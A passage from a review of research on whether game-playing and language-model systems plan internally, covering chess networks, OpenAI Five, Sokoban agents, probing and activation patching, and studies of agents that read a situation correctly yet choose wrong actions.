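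The agents could work with a different world model, but their performance collapsed when any amount of breadth-first search replaced their usual search method, even with the perfect simulator. Breadth-first search ignores the policy and tries every action in turn instead of concentrating on promising ones. Hamrick and colleagues think it failed because the value estimates were poor for actions that the policy rarely took.

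Hamrick and colleagues tested the common argument that planning makes an agent flexible, and found that it gave only limited help in unfamiliar mazes. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and then gave them new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, particularly for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores leveled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Planning could not make up for a policy and value estimates that did not carry over to new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if the policy and value estimates do carry over, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

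### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a program could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To play, their agent gets a prediction for every legal move and picks the move with the highest one. In the formal model's terms, the network supplies Q directly. They call this amortized planning, since Stockfish did the searching in advance.

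In fast games on Lichess, the agent earned a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- People tend to resign when they are losing badly, whereas programs play on, and the agent is poor at finishing won games.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two sets of ratings may not share a scale.
- The agent makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

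The study does not establish how much each of these contributes. Tactical mistakes are the most direct sign of missing search. The rating against programs is the better measure of what the agent lost, because it can be compared with Stockfish's. With the settings that produced the training data, Stockfish was rated 2713 against similar opposition, 414 points above the agent.

The trouble with won games came partly from the training data, which gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, so the agent did not learn to prefer faster mates. In one position, a smaller version chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Such an agent could switch between winning lines without finishing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish pick the move whenever the top five moves all had winning chances above 99 percent, so the agent's rating reflects a small amount of search.

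The agent also had no awareness of the game's earlier moves, so it could not tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which lets a player claim a draw. The researchers added a check that treated any such move as a draw, but the agent still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

Newer networks play better without search than earlier ones did. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a network on games that Leela had played against itself using search. Leela's move probabilities are trained to match the search's visit counts, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes, so the network is again imitating a planner. It scored 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it looked one move ahead. The agent from Ruoss and colleagues scored 2299 on the same scale. When used with search, the new network made Leela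 over 100 points stronger than an earlier network did, and Leela later beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve the network by having it play itself without search. They rewarded moves that improved its expected result and penalized it for dropping moves the original network had given a high probability. After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3. Some of the gain may be luck, since this was the best of many versions. Its success rate on checkmates in four moves rose from 77 to 81 percent.

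The original network solved 99.9 percent of mates in one, 92.6 percent of mates in three and 58.0 percent of mates in five. Longer mates give it more chances to make a mistake, since every move must be right, but the decline is also consistent with difficulty planning far ahead. Miłosz and colleagues say such networks play at master level. They avoid "grandmaster", the label Ruoss and colleagues use, because online ratings are much higher than ratings from in-person games and none of these networks has been tested in slow games.

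They also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions:

| | Puzzles solved | Rating relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.9% | 0 |
| Puzzle-trained network | 96.8% | −258 |

Each network beats the other on one of the two tasks. This is a double dissociation, but not between planning and choice. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop in playing strength to training on a fixed set of puzzle positions instead of positions from the network's own games.

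Another of their experiments isolates the choice of move more cleanly. The original network selected moves in two ways. The first picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities. The second shifted those probabilities toward the most likely moves, more strongly when the network was more certain of the game's outcome. The second was 361 points stronger. Both used the same network, so the difference came entirely from the rule for turning its outputs into a move.

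### Whether planning can be removed

Engineers can remove explicit planning at play time. This barely lowers performance in many Atari and control tasks, but it lowers ratings by hundreds of Elo points in chess and by over 2,000 in Go. Removing planning from training is harder, and whether it is possible depends on the task.

Programs can often play Atari games well without search. R2D2, an earlier program that trained and played without search, had a median score across 57 games of 1,921 percent of a human tester's. The median for MuZero, which uses search, was 2,041 percent, and it did better than R2D2 in 42 of the games. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero without search on Ms. Pacman, it still learned to play, but it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

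The strong chess and Go networks described above all learned from a search, either their own or Stockfish's. Even the one that Miłosz and colleagues trained without search had first learned by imitating a search, and it mostly learned to choose moves that it already rated highly. Among the positions that the original network got wrong, the new version corrected about 41 percent of those where the original had given the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05.

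Planning can also happen almost entirely during training. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the next few moves and positions in lines that Stockfish considered best. To choose a move, the network generates one such line, refines it over 20 rounds and plays the line's first move, without exploring a tree of alternatives. It was 542 Elo points stronger than a similar network using 100 simulations of tree search. Predicting positions as well as moves raised its agreement with Stockfish from 15 to 41 percent.

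But the tree search in that comparison was weak. With a larger training set, it added only two points to the rating of the network it was guiding. Ye and colleagues note that tree search relies on good value estimates, and theirs came from a network that played poorly on its own.

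## Planning learned inside a single network

A network that plays without search may still be planning internally, but its moves alone can't show whether it is. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. It had no search procedure and was not given the rules, yet in one puzzle it passed up a free rook and offered its queen twice to force checkmate. Across 10,000 new puzzles it found the right move 56 percent of the time, against 18.6 percent for copying the move from the most similar training position. So it was doing more than recalling positions, but it may have learned to recognize promising sacrifices without working out the moves that follow. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, makes the same point about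 strong moves in general and calls for evidence of how a program chose them.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This test does not require a separate planning module.

### Forecasts in OpenAI Five

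In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to break into each other's base. A game lasts about 40 minutes and takes thousands of actions. OpenAI Five used five recurrent networks, each controlling one character. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one moment to the next as a memory. OpenAI Five did not use search or a separate world model.

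Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) report in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the system's training discounted future rewards by a factor of 1 − 1/6300 per step. Since a step lasted about 0.13 seconds, a reward ten minutes away still counted for about half its value. But the learning signals that adjusted the network's memory passed back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Training therefore favored far-sighted play without directly teaching the memory to hold an intention for even a minute.

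To test whether it did so anyway, the researchers trained small networks called decoders to use the hidden state to predict events such as a player destroying a tower or reaching part of the map. The target was 1 just before the event and was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step, so it was about 0.6 a minute beforehand. The training data came in 34-second slices, and the decoder's own prediction at the end of each slice was used in place of the unseen future, so it could learn about events beyond the slice.

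In tests on 1,000 games of self-play, the decoders made correct forecasts further in advance when they used hidden states from later in training. During the first game against the champions, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy those towers. In the second game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy character came to defend it. Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

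However, a forecast decoded from the network's hidden state may reflect a predictable situation instead of a plan. If five characters have gathered beside a weakened tower, a spectator can tell what will happen next. The decoders could also predict the enemy's objectives from the same hidden state, and the network was certainly not planning those. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their decoders with ones that saw only the raw game information, which would have shown how much could be predicted from the situation alone. They also did not alter a forecast inside the network to see whether the team then acted differently.

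Forecasts of the team's own objectives were best after about 10,000 versions of the network, while forecasts of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at 56,000. The team's own behavior may have been easier to predict, so that those forecasts reached their ceiling sooner. The difference in timing therefore doesn't establish that planning matured before awareness. The experiment gives good evidence of awareness in Endsley's broad sense, which includes projection, and much weaker evidence of planning.

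### Forecasts that language models do not use

A network such as a language model can hold a forecast without using it. Language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 models the first line of a rhyming couplet and used probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the models' internal activity. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word better than probes at the words that followed, although the rhyme was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, probes could not predict words that far ahead.

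Ma and Rui then used *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose the first line ends in "fright". They also run the model on a version ending in "fear" and copy its activity at one point in the text into the "fright" run. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the model was using the rhyme information stored at that point.

| Model | Lines that switched rhyme after patching the last word | After patching the line break |
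|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break had almost no effect in the other 11 models either. Nearly all the models use the last word of the first line directly when they produce a rhyme, not the forecast at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B passes the rhyme to the line break and uses it from there, mostly through five *attention heads*, the components that carry information between positions. The patching used only five pairs of lines, so the 67 percent is rough, but the contrast with the other models is large.

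A forecast that affects the output may still not be a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar condition. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Switching off the internal features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying those features in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely.

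This is planning over a distance of one word. When the researchers changed the rhyme that the larger models had planned for a couplet, about 40 percent of the new lines rhymed exactly as intended. The words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models had planned the rhyme but hardly any of the words before it.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network without its tree search. The network processes each of the board's 64 squares as a separate input position, which lets researchers examine the activity on each square.

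"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, on the assumption that simple rules of thumb would not be enough to solve them. In one, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

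The first experiment was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on the altered position and copied its activity on one square, in one layer, into the run on the original position. When they copied the square where the third move would land, in the tenth of the 15 layers, the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other moves) fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 37 percent.

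The researchers then traced how this information reached the first move. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's (in the example, from h4 to g6). Blocking that single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Blocking all 4,095 of the head's other connections had much less effect.

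Other heads follow how particular pieces move, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In longer puzzles, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its destination square. If the third move was a rook to h4, for example, the rook heads could no longer pass on what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the best evidence that the network takes the consequences of a future move into account, as the second part of Bush and colleagues' test requires.

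Finally, a probe trained on the network's activity predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 percent accurate on a network with random connections, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself. On its own, this result would be open to the same doubt as the OpenAI Five forecasts, but the two interventions make it much more convincing.

The puzzles were a favorable sample, though. Leela had solved all of them, and in 83 percent the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives.

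*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed both points. Cruz used probes to recover some information about the fifth and seventh moves from the network, although accuracy for the seventh was low. In 609 positions with two about equally good lines, disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This would be expected if the network were comparing the two lines.

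How the network looks ahead depends heavily on the kind of position. The attention head that carries information from the third move to the first matters most when the opponent captures on the square the first move went to, especially if checkmate follows. Cruz acknowledges that this apparent look-ahead could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning. The head also responds to similar patterns two moves later in a line, which suggests that the network can reuse the procedure. But this procedure is narrower than tree search, which works the same way in any position.

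In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of a newer version of Leela's network contributed to its top two moves in each position. The two sets of features overlapped by only 7 percent on average, with under 2 percent overlap when the network strongly preferred one move and about 8 percent when it had no strong preference. The network seems to process rival moves in parallel, largely with different features. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how later layers can override a solution that earlier layers have found, so look-ahead does not always determine the move.

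### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without search or an explicit world model. The network processes the board three times before each move.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the network's activity. For each square, one predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off it, if at all. The other predicted the direction from which the player's character would next step onto it. Together, the predictions form a map of the planned routes. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The OpenAI Five study lacked this comparison. When the researchers made the character stand still for the first five steps, the maps grew more accurate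 as the network kept processing the board.

The researchers then tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. Using the patterns the probes had learned, they adjusted the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the character, or a box, toward the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after random adjustments of similar size.

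| Layer adjusted | Character's route | Random adjustment | Box's route | Random adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it also evaluates them was less direct and consisted mainly of examples in which the map first showed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked.

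In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the character sometimes paced in circles, a behavior that training had encouraged and that gave the network time to improve its plan before pushing any boxes.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network builds its plans. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. A high number in one of the "right" channels means that a box on that square will go right. The network starts short paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them toward each other, square by square. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, leaving room for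 another. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network evaluates paths through this erasing and suppressing, a mechanism that the earlier examples only suggested.

The connections that extend a path also encode where a box ends up when the player pushes it in a given direction. So the network has learned part of a world model, even though it was never trained to predict the next position.

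### Plans, facts and choices in the same network

Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels by what they represent, and the labels correspond fairly well to awareness, planning and choice.

| Channels | Number | What they represent | Closest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 8 | Where the targets, boxes and character are | Awareness |
| Path | 59 | Where the boxes and character will go | Planning |
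| Next action | 8 | The move to make now | Choice |
| Unlabeled | 21 | No clear pattern | Unknown |

The researchers checked the labels by altering the channels to make the network take a different action. Changing the channels for the next action worked at least 98.9 percent of the time, and changing those for box paths worked 86.3 percent of the time. These results fit the idea that the network forms a plan and then uses it to choose the next move.

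They also erased what groups of channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3 percent. These results do not establish that the network can lose its planning and keep its awareness, because the researchers erased only stored information and the network could still compute information from the current board. The board shows where the boxes are at every step, whereas the network has to remember or rebuild a long plan. The experiment therefore shows where the network stores its plans, but not how well it would plan without information about where the boxes are.

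Lin and colleagues studied how the chess network Leela handles a position in which White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Black's rook on f7 cannot defend the pawn because a black knight on g7 is in the way. One feature in the network marks the squares that the opponent's rook covers, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activity to h7, so that the network represented the pawn as defended. The probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.8 to 9.3 percent, and features for queen attacks on h7 weakened or disappeared, much as a player who misremembers where a pawn is might reject a winning line. The experiment covers only one position, but it shows that researchers can make a network misrepresent one fact about the board and trace the effect through to its choice of move.

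The components overlap more than the table suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the Sokoban network's path channels also behave somewhat like values, because the stronger path wins. The network therefore makes much of the choice between routes within the plan, and the next-action channels mostly pass on the result. The entity channels help to stop paths at walls and targets, so an error in them would also spoil the plan. The layout may depend heavily on the network's design, which ties every channel to the squares of the board. OpenAI Five's hidden state has no such map, and nobody has sorted it into plans and facts in this way.

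When the parts share a network, researchers can no longer cleanly remove or replace one of them. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the Sokoban network has no search to switch off, but researchers can still adjust its planning. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks of the same design that were trained separately. This partly meets Davies's condition that the systems under comparison share a layout, at least for networks built alike.

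## Wrong choices after correct reading or calculation

If choice is separate from planning and awareness, a system should sometimes work out the right action, or know every relevant fact, and still choose the wrong action. The evidence that people with frontal lobe damage do this is thin, but machines are easier to test. Researchers can look for the right answer inside a network that gave the wrong one, or ask a system about the facts and the action separately.

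### Winning moves that disappear inside Leela's network

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* looks for correct moves that Leela's chess network, playing without search, reaches in an earlier layer and then loses. The network's move probabilities come from the last of its 15 layers. To see which move the network would have played if it had stopped at an earlier layer, the researchers use the *logit lens*, which sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the earlier layer's activity straight to the network's output.

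The chess network generally chooses better moves when it stops at a later layer. Its rating is 1670 if it stops one layer early and 2268 if it runs to the end. But earlier layers favor some good moves that later layers rank lower. In one position with a forced checkmate in two, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network gave it a probability of only 5.8 percent.

The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same filters for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues. In each puzzle, the right first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the final one. The network also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the preceding moves had been played, so it could finish a winning line that it did not start. About 87 percent of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network plays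 a quiet move instead of the solution.

The researchers tested whether the network had failed to look ahead in these positions by repeating the experiments that had first revealed its look-ahead. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. In 86 percent of the forgotten puzzles they tested, disturbing the third move's destination square hurt the winning move much more than disturbing a random square usually did. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

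Leela's value output estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network preferred. To get these ratings, the researchers had to play each move on the board and then have the network evaluate the result. This amounts to a search one move deep, so the ratings don't show that the network recognized the better move when it chose the worse one. In the puzzle position itself, the network put the chance of winning at 21.6 percent, compared with 75.6 percent after the right move.

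The low figure does not prove that the network missed the win, either. The value output is trained to predict the result of the game, which depends on the moves that follow. The researchers averaged its estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the probability that the network would play that move. The average chance of winning was 23.0 percent, close to the 21.6 percent that the network gave directly. A network that usually goes wrong in such positions will win few of them, so its estimate should be low whether or not it has found the winning line.

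To find out why the network doesn't choose the winning moves, the researchers used an old version of Stockfish that scores features such as king safety and threats separately. They measured how the moves favored by each layer would change these scores. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, the researchers then calculated the average change in the network's activity that would strengthen its preference for reducing threats. They shifted the activity in the opposite direction just before the final layer.

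This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing the activity in random directions helped much less. A preference for safe play therefore seems to influence which moves the network drops.

It is less clear that the preference overrides a finished calculation. The middle layers favor aggressive moves, so they may sometimes rank a sacrifice first without calculating what follows. To test this, the researchers took puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end, and blocked the connection that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The right move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, or 44.4 percent when they also blocked a backup connection. Blocking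 similar connections elsewhere had this effect in under 10 percent. Look-ahead may have produced the right move in a larger share of the puzzles, since the information can take other routes, but the experiment does not show that it did so in most of them.

The steering has a similar weakness, because it also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles in which no layer had found the solution, where there was no earlier answer to restore. The solution to a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so a network that sacrifices more often will solve more puzzles whatever it has calculated. The researchers tested the steering only on puzzles, not in full games, where the extra aggression might do harm.

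The final layer also corrects errors, so engineers could not simply remove it. Of the 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved under the same filters, the layer before the final one had the right first move in only 76.7 percent. The final layer therefore corrected about 5,500 puzzles in this collection and spoiled about 3,800. It seems to apply a preference that usually helps but sometimes replaces a better move with a worse one.

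These are still mistakes by the standard of the search that the network learned to imitate. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the right move. Search also fixes most of the errors in normal play. Leela finds the right move in 54 percent of the forgotten puzzles when it can examine up to eight positions, and in 99 percent when it can examine up to 2,048. An explicit planner can therefore correct a bad choice by the network that guides it.

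### Good actions that a probe can find

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in language-model agents, which act one step at a time and see the result of each step. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In the first task, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 25-cell grid. It sees only the four neighboring cells, but the prompt lists every free or blocked cell it has found so far. The models reached the goal on only 13 to 58 percent of the maps. They often stepped back and forth between the same cells, and the smallest model did so at least once on 81 percent of the maps.

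The researchers defined the best move by calculating the shortest route to the goal on the map known so far, treating unexplored cells as free. They then trained a probe to estimate, from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything, how much distance would remain after each possible move. If the model chose a worse move than the one the probe ranked first, it might have had the right information and failed to use it.

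The second task, WebShop, is a simulated shopping site. The agent searches for products, clicks on them and buys one, and its reward depends on how well the purchase matches its instructions. Because there is no map from which to calculate the best action, the researchers let the model continue 40 times from each product it might click and averaged the rewards. The probe had to predict which of two products would lead to the higher average.

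| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

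In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2 to 58.3 percent of states, while the reverse happened in at most 1.8 percent. In WebShop, the gap was smaller but still large. The WebShop states are not typical, however, because Luo and colleagues excluded the easiest choices by using only states in which the model sometimes clicked a different product when asked repeatedly.

The main doubt is whether the model computed the value of each move or the probe did. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, and the model's activity contains most of the information needed to calculate them. Another probe recovered the full map of free, blocked and unexplored cells in 72 to 80 percent of cases. The value probe might therefore have learned to combine the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles into a distance that the model never computed.

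The probe could do only so much on its own, because it is linear. It only adds up weighted numbers and cannot try out routes one by one. It also ranked moves well when a known obstacle forced a detour, a case that counting the cells to the goal gets wrong. But on such a small grid, a weighted sum might still rank many moves correctly. Training the same probe on an untrained network, or on the map itself, would show how many. Jenner and colleagues made the first kind of comparison for chess, and Bush and colleagues made the second for Sokoban. Luo and colleagues compared their value probes only with simple rules, which used the distance ignoring obstacles and, in WebShop, how much the product's wording overlapped with the instructions.

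The standard for a correct move is also debatable, because it treats unexplored cells as free although the prompt specifies that unknown does not mean free. A cautious agent could have reason to take a longer route through cells it has already seen. That could explain some of the disagreements, though not the walking back and forth.

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models use the values. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe had learned had little consistent effect. They then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport. For the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. They learned how the network's activity typically changed when the decoded distances changed, and added similar changes during a run. This shifted the models more reliably toward the move that was best according to the probe, especially in later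 layers.

Finally, they let the probe pick the better action throughout a task and used the second method to push the model toward it. The success rate on 100 test maps rose from 14 to 30 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58 to 64 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. On the WebShop tasks they used, the average reward rose from 0.473 to 0.501, from 0.417 to 0.458 and from 0.358 to 0.452 respectively. Part of the grid improvement may have come simply from the researchers also replacing any move off the grid or into a known obstacle with the probe's best valid move.

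These gains do not settle the doubt about the probe, because feeding its answers back to the model would help just as much if the probe had learned to calculate distances itself. The study is good evidence that the models had enough information to choose better than they did, but weaker evidence that they had already planned the better action.

### Asking about the facts and the action separately

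Questioning a system directly avoids the problem of a trained probe, because the system has to produce the answers itself. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) questioned 18 systems in 19,663 states. Most of the states came from simulated household chores, a grid world and a cooking game, and the rest from customer service, programming and similar work. Seventeen systems select an answer from a list in one pass, without writing out their reasoning. The eighteenth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, reasons before it answers.

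In each state, the researchers asked the system which action to take next and, separately, a few factual questions, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent was holding, or whether the policy allowed a refund. The system answered each question without seeing its other answers. A state counted as correctly read only if every factual answer was right. The table shows the results for four of the systems, and how often a system would have both misread the state and chosen a wrong action if the two kinds of mistake were unrelated.

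| System | Both right | Only facts right | Only action right | Both wrong | Both wrong if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 15.0% |

GPT-6.1 got a fact wrong in 5.7 percent of states (4.0 plus 1.7) and the action wrong in 11.6 percent (9.9 plus 1.7). Both mistakes occurred together in 1.7 percent of states. That is about two and a half times the 0.66 percent (0.057 × 0.116) expected if they were unrelated, but well below the 5.7 percent expected if every misreading led to a wrong action. Reading and acting are therefore linked, but far from identical. Some of the link may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since a long, confusing state could cause both mistakes without one causing the other.

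Many of GPT-6.1's wrong actions were as good as the official answer. Li and colleagues replayed the wrong actions in the three simulators and calculated how much worse each one was. Among GPT-6.1's errors after correct reading, the share that were no worse was 34 percent in the household simulator, 64 percent in the grid world and 96 percent in the cooking game. If half of the 9.9 percent in the table were acceptable, the expected share of states with both answers wrong under independence would be 0.38 percent, and the link between reading and acting would look stronger.

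In 80 percent of its customer service errors, GPT-6.1 checked with the customer again or looked something up again when the official answer was to go ahead. The rechecking may reflect caution more than poor decision making, and Burnell and colleagues would class it as a propensity rather than an ability.

### Why better readers make more of their mistakes after reading correctly

GPT-6.1 had read every fact correctly before 85 percent of its wrong actions. The share was 81 percent for Gemma-4-31B, 73 percent for JEV and 49 percent for Kev-9B. It tends to be higher for better systems, and much of the increase occurs because they misread less often and so make fewer errors after a misreading. A system that never misread anything would have a share of 100 percent, even if it made only one error.

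If reading and acting were unrelated, the share of wrong actions that follow a correct reading would equal the proportion of states that a system reads correctly, which is 94 percent for GPT-6.1 and 60 percent for Kev-9B. The actual shares are lower because a misreading makes a wrong action more likely. A high share is therefore not evidence that reading and acting are less closely related.

A more informative measure is how often a system acts wrongly once it has the facts. Kev-9B chose wrongly in 31 percent of the states it read correctly, and GPT-6.1 in 10.5 percent, about a third as often. GPT-6.1 misread states a seventh as often as Kev-9B. Better systems are better at both reading and choosing, but reading improves faster. Li and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that larger language models improve faster at answering the separate parts of a question than at combining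 them.

Comparing two of the other systems gives a double dissociation:

| System | All facts right | Action right |
|---|---|---|
| Torchcast-27B | 85.8% | 67.8% |
| Clef-27B | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Torchcast reads slightly better than Clef but acts much worse. As with the patients, a single shared resource cannot explain both differences. The comparison is fairer than most because both systems come from the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B. But it does not show that reading and deciding use separate machinery, because the two systems produce their answers in different ways. Questions about actions can also have dozens of options, and Torchcast might handle long lists badly.

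A further experiment held the system constant and edited a single field in a record in some customer-service states, so that the policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22 to 57 percent of the cases where they should have.

### When the facts settle the action

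A wrong action after correct answers shows a failure of choice only if the questions covered everything that mattered to the choice. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a mug. It is in the middle of the room with empty hands, and its last action succeeded. In one version it has seen the mug in a cabinet, and in another on a shelf. The right next move differs between the two versions, but questions about the robot's location, hands and last action have the same answers in both, so those answers aren't enough to determine where it should go.

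Li and colleagues turn this into a formal test that does not involve any AI system. Let S be a group of states in which all the factual questions have the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in state s. The questions are sufficient for that group if

⋂ₛ∈S G(s) ≠ ∅

In words, all the states in the group must share at least one right action. Checking the states two at a time is not enough to establish this. If the right actions are A or B in the first state, B or C in the second, and A or C in the third, each pair of states shares a right action, but no action is right in all three.

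The researchers could not show that their questions passed this test for the natural states, so the 19,663 results mix bad choices with cases where facts were missing. They therefore generated 1,200 states in which the facts determine the action. In each state, a household robot or a customer-service agent has four rules in order and must follow the first that applies, or take a default action if none does. A record of events establishes the four facts that the rules depend on, along with four irrelevant ones.

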